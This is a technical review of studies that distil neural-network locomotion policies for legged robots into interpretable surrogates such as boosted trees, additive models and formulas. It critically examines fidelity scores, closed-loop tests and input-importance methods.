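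If a surrogate and its teacher are both deterministic and start in the same state under the same conditions, a surrogate that always chose the teacher's actions would earn exactly the teacher's return. A reliably higher return, such as Acero and Li report for some boosted models, is therefore evidence that the surrogate acts differently from the teacher. The difference can be small. For example, a surrogate that pushes off slightly harder at each step might follow the commanded speed better while keeping an R² of 0.98.

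The mismatch seen in games also occurs in self-driving cars, where errors build up over time too. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compared many models' errors on recorded drives with how well they drove in simulation and found only a weak correlation. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives a correlation of 0.39 between mean squared error and driving success, and more than 0.6 for mean absolute error, which gives less weight to large errors. In *VISTA 2.0* (2021), plain imitation had a lower error on recorded data than a rival method but strayed further from the centre of the lane and crashed more often. A fidelity score can still rule out bad surrogates with little computation, but it is a poor way to choose between good ones.

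### FIPE's objective

Liu and colleagues developed FIPE because they think methods like VIPER pursue the wrong goal for an explanation. VIPER's weighting is sensible for a controller, but a tree that is wrong about the states with low weights still misdescribes the teacher. FIPE subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the return:

$$R_t = U_t(s) - \eta\,\bigl(\pi^*(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s)\bigr)^2 .$$

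Here $U_t(s)$ is the discounted return from step $t$, and the bracket is the difference between the teacher's and the surrogate's probabilities for the action. The coefficient $\eta$ sets the weight of fidelity relative to return.

FIPE uses the penalty to choose between fitted surrogates, not to fit the tree itself. As in DAgger, the teacher and surrogate share control while FIPE collects data. FIPE then compares a surrogate fitted to the earlier data with one fitted to the new data and keeps the one with the higher penalised return. It stores at most ten surrogates. After each round, it runs a short test to move better surrogates up the ranking, and it drops the lowest when the list is full.

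With three marines, this raised the tree's agreement from DAgger's 0.717 to 0.893 and its win rate from 0.772 to 0.877. With eight, the win rate rose only from 0.228 to 0.240. Each figure is an average over 200 battles, so chance could easily produce that difference. The large gains with eight marines came from replacing the tree with two other kinds of model, both much harder to read. Liu and colleagues report no run with the penalty but without the ranking, so it isn't clear which of the two helped with three marines.

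They argue that the penalty does not reduce return in the long run, because it shrinks to zero as the surrogate converges on the teacher. This requires a surrogate that can represent the teacher, which a small tree often cannot do. When it can't, $\eta$ sets the trade-off between matching the teacher and performing well. For a walking robot, an engineer could use the squared difference in joint targets as the penalty, with a large $\eta$ for a surrogate meant to explain the teacher and a small one for a replacement controller.

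### Measurements worth reporting

The test data should be whole episodes the surrogate never trained on, preferably including some commanded speeds missing from the training data. They should also include disturbed states, scored separately. To collect these, an engineer can push the simulated robot sideways and record the teacher's actions over the next second. In the driving study from 2018, errors on images from side-mounted cameras, which resemble the view from a car that has drifted, predicted driving quality better than errors on the forward view alone. Scores for critical moments, such as when a foot lands, may help too. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites earlier work in which error predicted success better when measured only on the critical parts of a task.

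R² should be reported separately for each joint, alongside the repeat-the-last-command baseline. If eleven joints score 0.99 and one knee scores 0.60, the average is still 0.96. Pooling all the joints into one calculation can be even more misleading. Suppose the average targets for hip, thigh and calf are 0, 0.8 and −1.5 radians, and each varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2. A surrogate that always outputs each joint's average would never move a leg, but its pooled R² would be about 0.96.

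In closed-loop tests, the surrogate should act alone for full episodes, with the same starting states, commands and pushes as the teacher. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, likewise calls for full-task runs alongside validation loss. The results should include the return, the number of falls, the error in following the commanded speed, and how abruptly the joint commands change. Kohler and colleagues average each surrogate's return over 100 episodes and then take the interquartile mean across surrogates, which leaves out the best and worst quarters. This works well for comparing methods, but applying it to the episodes of a single robot would make a surrogate that falls in one episode out of five look as if it never fell.

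The whole procedure needs to be repeated with several random seeds for both the teacher and the surrogate. Liu and colleagues repeated the extraction ten times for each method. Acero and Li describe one teacher per gait, so a difference of a few per cent in return may come from that particular network rather than the kind of surrogate.

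## Results on walking and running robots

Acero and Li's study of the Unitree A1 appears to be the only one so far to fit boosted trees, additive models or formulas to a neural network and then use them in its place to control a realistic model of a commercial legged robot. Yasui and colleagues studied a simpler running robot and used surrogates only to explain its network.

### Four gaits and their reward machines

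Acero and Li trained a separate network for each of four gaits. In a walk, the robot's feet step one after another. In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs move together. In a pace, both legs on the same side move together, and in a bound, the front pair alternates with the hind pair.

To teach the network a particular gait, they used the reward machines that DeFazio and colleagues had developed. A reward machine is a short list of states, with rules for moving between them, that tracks which foot contacts should come next. A trot needs only two states. The first lasts until the front left and hind right feet are on the ground and the other two are in the air. The robot then earns a reward, and the machine switches to the second state, which lasts until the opposite pair has landed. Whether a foot contact earns a reward therefore depends on what came before, so the network needs the machine's current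 state as an input, which the A1's pose marker and step counter provide. All other inputs are the same for the four gaits.

This input probably makes the networks easier to copy. With a single split on the marker, a tree can give different commands for the two halves of a stride. The marker changes only when the correct feet have landed. If a surrogate puts a foot down late, it keeps receiving the marker for the unfinished step, whereas an ordinary clock would advance before the foot landed. Acero and Li describe their approach as independent of how the teacher was trained, but all four of their teachers had a reward machine.

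Each teacher trained for 1,500 PPO updates in 1,024 simulated copies of the robot. The total of 205 hours works out at 24 control steps per copy and update:

$$1{,}500 \times 1{,}024 \times 24 \times 0.02 \text{ s} \approx 205 \text{ hours}.$$

This is much less than in earlier work, and Acero and Li credit the reward machines for the difference. But the earlier work they cite trained a robot to cross uneven terrain, which is a harder task.

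### How closely the surrogates match

These are the R² scores on the held-out fifth of each dataset:

| Surrogate | Walk | Trot | Pace | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.979 | 0.991 | 0.982 | 0.964 |
| GBM | 0.971 | 0.986 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| Formulas | 0.681 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.656 |

The boosted models' typical error is 10 to 22 per cent of the standard deviation of the teacher's commands, compared with 52 to 59 per cent for the formulas. Acero and Li give one score per gait, not per joint, so a large error at a single joint, such as a knee, would be hard to notice.

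In every gait, the EBMs left between 22 and 31 per cent less of the variance unexplained than the GBMs did. A GBM can represent interactions among three inputs and an EBM with pair terms cannot, but this result doesn't show that such interactions are unimportant in walking. With the libraries' default settings, an EBM goes through thousands of rounds of boosting, while a GBM probably stops at 100 trees. The two models also had different test sets, because each surrogate helped to generate its own data.

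Trotting was the easiest gait to copy for all three kinds of surrogate, followed by pacing, walking and bounding. The difficulty therefore seems to come from the teacher networks. Perhaps bounding involves harder landings and needs sharper changes in the commands. But each gait had only one teacher, so it is equally possible that the bounding network happened to learn a more complicated function than the others.

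### Walking without the teacher

Acero and Li then had the finished surrogates control 26 simulated copies of the robot. They varied the alternation ratio from 1, where the teacher takes every step, to 0, where the surrogate acts alone. The boosted models kept roughly the same return at every ratio, but the formulas needed the teacher to take over frequently.

| Gait | GBM alone | EBM alone | Formulas at a ratio of 1/2 | Ratio below which the formulas' return drops rapidly |
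|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | over +10% | – | – | 1/6 |
| Trot | +3% | +3% | – | 1/6 |
| Pace | +2% | +2% | +12% | 1/4 |
| Bound | nearly +7% | nearly +7% | +10% | 1/4 |

The percentages compare average returns with the teacher's. Dashes mark combinations for which Acero and Li state no percentage.

Without the teacher, the GBMs and EBMs kept the robot walking steadily to the end of the test episodes in all four gaits. This is the most important result of the study, since the surrogates had never controlled the robot alone during data collection. The formulas kept it walking for a couple of gait cycles at most, and Acero and Li call them unusable in isolation.

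At a ratio of 1/6 the teacher acts every 0.12 seconds, and at 1/4 every 0.08 seconds. Good returns at higher ratios are therefore weak evidence that the formulas can walk by themselves, because the teacher corrected them several times per stride. In the pacing tests, a formula with an R² of 0.73 supplied half of the actions and the return was still 12 per cent above the teacher's, a result that, taken alone, would make the formula look like an excellent controller.

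No surrogate in the study has an average R² between 0.73 and 0.95, so the results don't show how accurate a surrogate must be for the A1 to walk. There may be no R² threshold for walking, since two surrogates with the same R² can differ in whether they include an input that matters for balance.

Acero and Li also show image sequences of the surrogates' gaits. The GBM and EBM gaits look alike, and the formulas' gaits look worse. But they show none for the teachers, and they do not measure stride frequency or footfall timing. A surrogate could therefore walk stably and earn a high return with a gait somewhat different from its teacher's.

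### Why a surrogate might beat its teacher

It's strange that a distilled policy would outperform the original. Acero and Li attribute most of the gains to better tracking of the commanded forward and turning speeds, but do not explain why the surrogates track them better.

Some of the gains may be chance. Suppose each of the 26 copies ran one episode, and the returns varied between episodes by 10 per cent of their average. The difference between two such averages would then have a standard error of

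$$10\% \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{26}} \approx 2.8\% .$$

The gains of 2 and 3 per cent would be well within the noise, while a gain of 7 per cent would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance and one of 10 per cent very unlikely. The GBM and EBM for a gait are also both compared with the same teacher, so a few unlucky episodes for the teacher would make both surrogates look good.

Sampling noise in the teachers' actions could also have given the surrogates an unfair advantage if Acero and Li left it on during the tests. The surrogates' R² scores suggest that it was off, at least during data labelling. No surrogate can predict random noise in held-out labels, and the EBM reached an R² of 0.991 on the trotting data, so noise can have made up at most about 1 per cent of the variance there.

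I think smoothing is the most plausible explanation for the larger gains. A network may react erratically to small differences between states. A surrogate fitted by least squares averages over many similar states, so it loses some of these reactions, which may help the robot. The walking and bounding GBMs copied their teachers less closely than the trotting and pacing ones and had larger gains. This fits the explanation, though four gaits are too few to establish a pattern. An engineer could test the explanation by smoothing the teacher's output over neighbouring states and measuring the return.

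Smoothing can help only if the teacher has room for improvement. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled networks for ten standard tasks into decision trees. In a spacecraft-landing task, a tree earned 233 on average, while its PPO teacher earned only 149. They suggest that the teacher had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. But in a version of the task with continuous thrust, a better teacher earned 262 and its tree 236. The two trees scored about the same, so a weak first teacher would explain the first tree's advantage equally well. The A1 teachers may also have been weak, since Acero and Li do not report whether the teachers' returns were still rising after 1,500 updates.

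### What the A1 tests leave out

Acero and Li's preprint reports no tests on a physical robot, no tests with pushes or rough ground, and no repeat runs with other random seeds. The version published at IROS, a robotics conference, is also eight pages long, which leaves little room for extra experiments.

These tests were feasible, since DeFazio and colleagues demonstrated networks trained by the same method on a real quadruped and compared the stability of their gaits on different terrains. A push would be especially informative because it puts the robot into states that ten minutes of ordinary walking probably didn't include. Walking for 20 seconds on its own shows that a surrogate can correct its own small errors, but not that it can recover from a push.

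Repeating the experiment with a second walking network, trained with a different seed, would matter just as much. That network might be easier or harder to copy, and the 10 per cent gain might disappear.

A separate learned model, the state estimator, infers the A1's body velocity and foot forces from other sensor readings. If the surrogate raises a hip command because the estimated velocity is sideways, an investigator can see that in the surrogate. But if the robot was standing still, the error came from the estimator, which remains a black box.

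Acero and Li conclude that they are the first to show that interpretable models can serve as policies for robot locomotion. That claim is too broad, since Bastani and colleagues had extracted a decision tree for a simulated running robot in 2018, though the tree had thousands of nodes. Their narrower claim, to be the first to distil locomotion policies into GBMs, EBMs and formulas, is more convincing.

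### Ten phases of a running robot

Yasui and colleagues object that a surrogate fitted to all time steps at once cannot separate the phases of a stride. An input may matter a lot at landing and not at all in the air, and an average over the whole walk would hide this. The objection applies only partly to Acero and Li's models, because a GBM can split on the reward machine's state and an EBM can include that state in its pair terms. It does apply to importance scores averaged over an episode.

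Their own experiments use HalfCheetah, a standard simulated robot that moves in two dimensions and has a front leg and a back leg. The policy receives 17 inputs and outputs six torques, each between −1 and 1, and the robot earns reward for running forward as fast as possible. They trained the network with TD3, an algorithm that produces a deterministic policy. It reached an average return of 9,668, in line with good results for TD3.

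None of the inputs marks the phase of the stride, so Yasui and colleagues had to find the phases in the data. They recorded five episodes of 1,000 steps. A method called UMAP then placed the 5,000 states on a two-dimensional map, with similar states close together, and a clustering algorithm grouped neighbouring states. They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and kept the one that made the next cluster easiest to predict, which means the lowest value of

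$$H_c = -\sum_i p_i \sum_j p_{ij} \ln p_{ij} .$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of states in cluster $i$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share of those whose next state falls in cluster $j$. $H_c$ is zero if each cluster always leads to a single successor. A cluster that leads to two successors equally often adds 0.69 times its share of the states. $H_c$ was lowest with ten clusters, which Yasui and colleagues interpret as phases. They then fitted EBMs to each phase.

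| Phase | What the robot is doing | States | Most common next phase | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the air, legs extended | 764 | 1 (74%) | 0.76 |
| 1 | Landing on the front leg | 622 | 2 (98%) | 0.61 |
| 2 | Pulling in the back leg | 645 | 3 (95%) | 0.70 |
| 3 | Pulling in the back leg | 621 | 4 (98%) | 0.65 |
| 4 | Leaning back | 615 | 5 (87%) | 0.72 |
| 5 | Rising into the air | 546 | 0 (51%) or 6 (45%) | 0.90 |
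| 6 | In the air, leaning further back | 260 | 7 (79%) | 0.68 |
| 7 | Landing on the back leg or both | 251 | 8 (nearly 100%) | 0.68 |
| 8 | Pushing off again | 324 | 9 (92%) | 0.85 |
| 9 | Rising into the air | 352 | 0 (76%) | 0.82 |

The robot thus has a short cycle through Phases 0 to 5 and a long cycle through all ten phases. Yasui and colleagues interpret the long cycle as occurring when the robot fails to return directly from Phase 5 to Phase 0.

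They conclude that the network has internally acquired a phase structure. The evidence doesn't support the word "internally", because they analysed only the states the robot passes through, not the network's hidden units. Any controller that makes the robot run regularly would produce a similar sequence. In Phases 1 to 7, at most 3 per cent of the states are followed by another state in the same phase, so these phases nearly always last a single control step and are close to a numbered series of snapshots of one stride. The table does show that the gait is nearly periodic and has two variants, which would be useful to know even without a surrogate.

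### Is qualitative agreement enough?

An R² of 0.61 at the moment of landing is poor, but Yasui and colleagues argue that an explanation does not need to reproduce the exact torques. They consider an interpretation qualitatively valid if the surrogate captures the policy's general tendencies and the relative importance of its inputs.

This would be a reasonable standard if there were separate evidence that the EBMs had measured the importance of the inputs correctly. The only evidence given is the fit itself, and a fit of 0.61 is compatible with serious mistakes. Suppose a torque is the sum of two parts. One depends on the front thigh's angle and accounts for 61 per cent of the variance. The other accounts for the remaining 39 per cent and is proportional to the product of the body's height and its pitch velocity, each measured from its average. If the three inputs vary independently, the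 best surrogate built as a sum of one-input curves has an R² of exactly 0.61. It gives zero importance to height and pitch velocity, two of the three inputs that determine the torque, because each has no effect on average when the other varies freely.

The teacher is deterministic, so the 39 per cent that the surrogate misses comes from the network's response to its 17 inputs, not from noise. Yasui and colleagues attribute the gap to sharp impact forces, but the network does not receive contact forces, so an impact can affect the torques only through the positions and velocities it changes. The torque limits may contribute. Once some inputs have pushed a torque to its maximum of 1, others can't raise it further, so the effect of each input depends on the rest, which a sum of separate curves cannot represent.

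They report that control of the front foot dominates when the front leg lands, which is believable because it would be visible in the torque record itself. Their claim that the robot relies mainly on its distance from the ground while in the air is much less secure, because it depends on the EBM having correctly separated the effects of height, vertical speed and the thigh angles, which all change together during a jump.

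Averaged over all 5,000 states, the R² within phases is about 0.73, the same as for Acero and Li's trotting formulas, which could not keep the A1 walking. The comparison is a little unfair to the EBMs, because a score within one phase doesn't count how well they predict the differences between phases. A score for the whole gait would be higher. For example, it would be about 0.87 if half of the variance in the torques lay between phases.

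Yasui and colleagues do not report a test on held-out states, and they did not let the surrogates control the robot. Controlling the robot with surrogates would have required 60 EBMs, one for each torque in each phase, and a rule for assigning each new state to a phase. A closed-loop run would have shown whether the robot can run without the part of the torques that the surrogates miss, although an explanation doesn't strictly require such a test, since the network stays in control.

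### The branch after take-off

The robot can enter either the short cycle or the long one from Phase 5. Yasui and colleagues divided the Phase 5 states by which phase came next and fitted new EBMs to each group. The body's angle and the front thigh's angle strongly influenced the torques in both groups. Pitch velocity, the speed at which the body tips forwards or backwards, contributed much more in the group that went on to Phase 6. They conclude that the policy switches its next phase based on this velocity.

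But the policy is one fixed function from states to torques, and it does not change between the groups. What differs is which states each group contains. An EBM's importance score is the average size of an input's contribution, which depends on how much the input varies as well as on how strongly the policy responds to it. Take a policy that always adds 0.1 times the pitch velocity to a torque. If pitch velocity has a standard deviation of 1 radian per second in one group and 3 in the other, and both follow a bell curve, the average contributions are

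$$0.8 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.08 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 3 = 0.24 .$$

The heatmap would show a threefold difference even though the rule is identical. The two groups may also lie on different parts of the same curve, one steep and one flat. Plotting both groups' shape functions for pitch velocity on the same axes would help tell these cases apart, since a heatmap of averages does not show the shape of the curves.

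Another problem is that pitch velocity could predict the branch perfectly even if the network did not use it. Phase 6 is defined as a posture that leans further back in the air, and a robot that leaves the ground rotating backwards quickly will probably end up in that posture whatever its legs do in the next fraction of a second.

A simulation could show whether the network's response to pitch velocity selects the branch. An engineer could take Phase 5 states that led to Phase 6 and change only the pitch velocity reported to the network, leaving the robot's actual rotation unchanged. If the robot still entered Phase 6, the network's response to pitch velocity would not be what selects the branch. The surrogate suggested which input to change, but the experiment can be run without it.

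Yasui and colleagues also argue that an analysis of whole episodes would have missed this effect because pitch velocity matters only briefly, in Phase 5. Their own heatmaps contradict this, showing pitch velocity as a strong influence on the front foot in Phase 2 and the main influence on the front shin in Phase 4. Dividing the stride into phases is still a good idea, but this example is not the best argument for it.

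### Few studies of other legged robots

Ringer and Tokic included three simulated robots among their ten tasks. They fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to existing networks and compared the average returns:

| Robot | Network | Tree | Tree's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

Swimmer has only two motors and cannot fall over. The other two robots have six motors each, and Walker2d also has to balance on two legs. The return of Walker2d's tree had a standard deviation of 1,061 between episodes, compared with 401 for the network, so the tree must have done badly in quite a few episodes. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on the number of leaves probably caused the losses.

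These results contrast sharply with those on the A1, where boosted models lost no performance. A sum of many trees can produce far more distinct commands than a single tree with 1,024 leaves. The tasks also differ in ways that favour the A1. Its policy sends target angles to a spring-like controller, which keeps pulling each joint towards a sensible posture even when the target is slightly wrong, whereas HalfCheetah and Walker2d receive torques directly. The A1 also only had to follow moderate speed commands, while the other two receive more reward the faster they run, so any loss of precision lowers their reward. Boosted trees might therefore not do as well on a sprinting robot.

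A newer type of surrogate might reduce the jumps in a tree's output. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) fits trees that split on weighted sums of inputs and have a linear formula for each action in every leaf. Within a leaf, the commands change smoothly with the state. All the actions share the same splits, so an engineer could see which joints change behaviour together. Acero and Li's separate models for each joint don't show this. Across nine control tasks, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that their trees were smaller than the models from existing methods and copied the original networks more closely. They also used the extracted rules to improve those networks.

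Other recent work is related but does not fit a readable surrogate to a legged robot's policy. In *SMoSE*, Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues (2025) trained sets of simple controllers, with a readable rule for choosing among them, directly by reinforcement learning on six simulated tasks. This narrowed the gap to ordinary networks but did not close it. *QuadKAN* (2025) also trains a quadruped controller from scratch, using a network built from learned curves. *Symbolic learning of interpretable reduced-order models for jumping quadruped robots* (Buriani, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for formulas that describe how the robot's body moves, not how its controller chooses actions.

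Distilled policies have already run on physical robots. In *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026), a spiking network, which imitates the pulses of biological neurons, learned from a policy trained by reinforcement learning to keep a full-size humanoid balanced as it walked. A spiking network is no easier to read than an ordinary neural network, but the experiment weakens the argument that a physical robot is too demanding a test for a distilled policy. Researchers could try the same with boosted trees.

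## Whether the surrogate's explanation is true of the network

Because some of a robot's inputs carry the same information, a surrogate with perfect fidelity can still respond to the wrong ones. Suppose that, in steady walking, one joint's position always equals the previous command to that joint. The teacher's next command is 0.9 times the position, plus a rhythmic part that depends on other inputs. The surrogate uses the same formula, but with the previous command in place of the position. The two agree in every recorded state, so R² is 1.

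If a push then moves the joint by 0.2 radians while the previous action stays the same, the teacher shifts its target by 0.18 radians, but the surrogate doesn't shift its target. At the A1's stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, the joint resists the push with $20 \times 0.2 = 4$ newton-metres under the surrogate, but only $20 \times (0.2 - 0.18) = 0.4$ under the teacher. An engineer reading the surrogate would conclude that the joint holds firm when pushed, although the network lets it give way.

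More data from steady walking can't correct the mistake. If $x$ is the position and $p$ the previous action, then

$$\hat a = \text{rhythm} + 0.9\,\bigl[w\,x + (1-w)\,p\bigr]$$

fits the data perfectly for every $w$ between 0 and 1. Real inputs never coincide exactly, but small differences between them provide little evidence. If $x$ and $p$ typically differ by 0.02 radians and the command has a standard deviation of 0.2, the surrogate that uses only the wrong input still has an R² of

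$$1 - \left(\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 0.992 ,$$

which is slightly higher than any score in Acero and Li's study.

### How importance scores are computed

Acero and Li computed two importance scores for every input and drew partial dependence plots to find out what their GBMs respond to. All three methods can mislead when inputs are correlated.

The software computes feature importance from the splits in the trees. Each split reduces the squared error, and the software credits that reduction to the input the split tests. It adds up each input's credit over all the trees and divides by the total for all inputs, so the scores sum to 1. For example, a split on commanded speed that lowers the summed squared error from 0.40 to 0.04 adds 0.36 to the credit for commanded speed.

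When two inputs carry much of the same information, the trees can split almost entirely on the slightly better predictor, which then gets nearly all the credit. Inputs with few distinct values are also at a disadvantage. Commanded speed has four values, so the trees can split on it in only three places, compared with thousands for a joint angle.

Permutation importance is the drop in R² after shuffling one input's values among the recorded states and leaving everything else unchanged. For the pushed joint, the calculation here covers only the part of the command that depends on $x$ or $p$. Shuffling replaces each position with an unrelated one, and the mean squared difference between two unrelated values is twice their variance. R² therefore falls from 1 to −1 if the model uses only the position. The table compares three models that produce identical actions in steady walking.

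| Model | Fall in R² when position is shuffled | Fall in R² when previous action is shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, $0.9x$ | 2 | 0 |
| Surrogate, $0.9p$ | 0 | 2 |
| Surrogate, $0.45x + 0.45p$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the model that uses both inputs equally, each input scores a quarter of what one would score if used alone. If a model used four overlapping inputs equally, each would score a sixteenth. A group of inputs can therefore be essential to a policy even though each one ranks low.

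Partial dependence has a related problem, because the value it assigns to one input may not fit the rest of the recorded state. For example, setting a knee to its most bent position when the previous command was to straighten it creates a state that may never occur in walking. No training data constrained a tree's output in such a state, so the output depends on where the tree's splits happened to fall. The partial dependence curve averages these outputs with sensible ones.

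Permutation importance and partial dependence describe the surrogate's behaviour, but not necessarily the network's. Both methods need only inputs and outputs, not a readable model, so an engineer can just as easily shuffle the network's inputs and see how its commands change.

### What Acero and Li read off their surrogates

Acero and Li ranked the inputs by feature importance for each type of joint in each gait. The table shows the top-ranked inputs. Where a cell lists several, the top input differed between legs.

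| Gait | Hip command | Thigh command | Calf command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | Previous hip action | Previous thigh action | Previous hip or calf action |
| Trot | Previous hip action | Previous hip or thigh action | Previous hip or calf action |
| Pace | Previous hip action, hip velocity, step counter or foot height | Previous hip action, step counter or foot height | Previous hip or thigh action |
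| Bound | Previous hip action | Previous thigh action | Previous calf or hip action |

A previous action is the top-ranked input for every joint except some hips and thighs in the pace. The second and third inputs are often the reward machine's state, its step counter, foot height or the commanded forward speed, and otherwise mostly other previous actions. Permutation importance usually gives the same top input but differs more on the second and third. This agreement is reassuring about the GBMs, but it adds no evidence about the network because both scores describe the same trees.

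The high rank of the reward machine's state is easy to believe, because the other observations may not make clear which feet should land next. The calf results are stranger, because in the surrogate a calf's command often depends most on the previous command to a hip. The network may coordinate the joints this way, but all the joints move in the same rhythm in a regular gait, so the surrogate could use a hip command to time a calf's even if the network does not.

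For the EBMs, Acero and Li rank the inputs for the front left hip only. They also plot that hip's trotting command against the height of the front left foot, and they show the pair table for the hind right thigh that resembles a signed exclusive-or. The EBMs' top inputs differ from the GBMs', and Acero and Li conclude that an input's importance for the same task varies with the type of model.

The surrogates give different rankings of the inputs, but the network is a single function, and its response to its inputs does not depend on which model someone fits to it. The trotting GBM has a typical error of 12 per cent of the standard deviation of the teacher's commands, and the trotting EBM 10 per cent. On the same states, the typical difference between their commands is therefore at most about 21 per cent of that standard deviation, calculated from the unrounded errors. Models this close can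 still rank their inputs differently, so a reader cannot use a high R² to decide which ranking to believe.

The disagreement doesn't prove that either ranking is wrong. GBM feature importance measures reductions in error, whereas EBM importance measures the average size of an input's contribution and lists pairs of inputs separately. Each surrogate also had its own training data. An engineer could remove these differences by computing permutation importance for the GBM, the EBM and the network on the same states. Agreement between the two surrogates alone would still be weak evidence about the network, because the same overlap between inputs could distort both rankings.

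### Copied actions

The previous action is a useful input to a walking network because it carries information about the motors and helps the network avoid jerky commands, which designers commonly penalise.

But the previous action would probably rank high even if the network ignored it. The same network produced it 20 milliseconds earlier, when nearly all the inputs had similar values, so it summarises what the network responds to in one number. A surrogate with a limited number of trees can reduce its error quickly by using that number, whereas rebuilding the command from fifty sensor readings takes many more splits.

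Research on imitation learning shows that models do take this shortcut. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It scores well on recorded drives but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

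Their experiments covered a simple driving task, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained one set of imitators with the expert's previous action as an extra input, and another with random noise or nothing in its place. All the imitators reached almost zero error on held-out data. Those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they had a lower held-out error than the others but earned less reward.

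de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from an earlier driving study in which one model received the car's past positions and another did not. The model with the history predicted held-out actions better. On the road it covered a distance of 145, compared with 269 for the other, and needed more than twice as many interventions.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues tested whether imitators copy their own past actions, using a method that suits walking robots. They trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine, once on the expert's runs and once on the imitator's. If the imitator copies, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's. The imitators' actions were easier to predict on six simulated robots, with prediction errors ranging from about a third of the expert's for HalfCheetah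 to less than a thirtieth for a humanoid. Imitators with more predictable actions tended to get lower rewards. One two-legged walker fell because its right knee kept repeating the same command and never bent, and some HalfCheetahs never started moving.

The experts in both studies did not need their previous actions, so an imitator that relied on them was making a mistake. But Acero and Li's teachers for the A1 do receive their previous actions, so a surrogate that relies on them may be right.

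Acero and Li's use of DAgger also makes extreme copying unlikely. When the surrogate acts, its own slightly wrong command becomes the previous action in the next state, and the teacher's label records the network's response. On the two-legged walker, Wen and colleagues report that DAgger earned an average reward of 701 with 100 expert queries and 2,170 with 1,000, while the expert earned 2,428. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of queries on the driving task and tens of thousands on the hopping robot. Acero and Li had 30,000 labelled states per gait.

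The boosted models also walked by themselves, whereas a model that only repeats its last command would freeze. But a surrogate can walk and still depend too heavily on the previous action. The GBMs and EBMs usually came close to the teacher's commands, so the data contain few large differences between the surrogate's last action and the one the teacher would have taken. Without such differences, the fit can't easily separate the effect of the previous action from the effect of everything that action summarises.

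An engineer could test the surrogate's explanation by adding 0.1 to the previous thigh action in recorded states, leaving every other input unchanged, and running both models. If both thigh commands rise by about 0.08, the surrogate is right about this input. If the surrogate's command rises by 0.08 but the network's rises by only 0.01, the input's top place in the ranking is an artifact of the fitting. De Haan and colleagues similarly point out that setting the brake light by hand and watching the driver would show at once that the light doesn't cause braking.

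A human driver can answer only so many questions of this kind. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a method that identifies misleading inputs by changing the system's starting state, without querying the expert. An engineer can query a robot's network as often as needed, so there is no such limit to work around.

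### Comparing responses

The same test works for every input. Shift input $i$ in a recorded state $s$ by an amount $\delta$ and record the change in the network's command, $\Delta^*$, and in the surrogate's, $\hat\Delta$. Repeating this over many states and inputs gives a score for how well the responses match:

$$1 - \frac{\sum (\hat\Delta - \Delta^*)^2}{\sum (\Delta^*)^2} .$$

A surrogate that always responds like the network scores 1, and one that never responds scores 0. In the example of the pushed joint, shifting the position by 0.2 changes the network's command by 0.18 but leaves the surrogate's unchanged. Shifting the previous action changes the surrogate's command by 0.18 but leaves the network's unchanged. The score is therefore $1 - (0.18^2 + 0.18^2)/0.18^2 = -1$, although the R² on recorded actions is perfect.

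Shifting each of 50 inputs up and down in 1,000 states requires 100,000 runs of the network, which takes seconds. The shifts should be about as large as those a real disturbance would cause. Tiny shifts are useless for boosted models, because their output changes only in jumps.

Shifting one input alone can still produce a state that no robot would reach, where the network's output may not matter much. Pushing a simulated robot and comparing the two models' commands in the states that follow avoids this problem. A push changes many inputs at once, though, so this test can show that the surrogate responds wrongly but not which input is responsible. Engineers would therefore benefit from running both tests.

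The exclusive-or pattern calls for a slightly more careful test. Let $f(u, v)$ be the network's front left hip command when the hind right thigh's previous command is $u$ and its position is $v$, with all other inputs fixed. The EBM's table shows a positive contribution $c$ when $u$ is positive and $v$ negative, and $-c$ when the signs are reversed. It is tempting to try just the four combinations of signs. But adding $c/2$ for a positive $u$ and $c/2$ for a negative $v$, and subtracting $c/2$ for the opposite signs, gives exactly the same four results without any interaction. The engineer has to include values in the middle, for instance

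$$f(0.2, -0.2) - f(0.2, 0) - f(0, -0.2) + f(0, 0) .$$

This is zero if the effects of the two inputs are additive. It is close to $c$ if the network mainly responds when a positive command and a negative position occur together, as the EBM's table suggests.

Engineers can check local explanations in the same way. If an investigator concludes from an EBM that a high foot caused an unusual hip command, she can lower the foot-height input to the network and see whether its command returns to normal. If a certifier uses a GBM to find the input value at which a joint command would have passed a limit, he can give that value to the network and see whether its command passes the limit too.

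Looking inside the network is less conclusive. *SleepWalking* (2026) trained linear models to recover the inputs of a policy for the Unitree Go1, a relative of the A1, from the activity of the policy's hidden units. It reports that the previous action could still be recovered with high accuracy from the second hidden layer. The network had therefore not discarded this information by that layer and could be using it. But a layer can carry information that has little effect on the output, so the result does not settle how much the command depends on the previous action.

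### Gradients and retraining without sensors

In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied networks for the A1 without fitting a surrogate. Zhibin Li, the co-author of the distillation study, also worked on this one. The networks received nine types of measurement, 64 numbers in all, and learned to trot, bound and get up after a fall.

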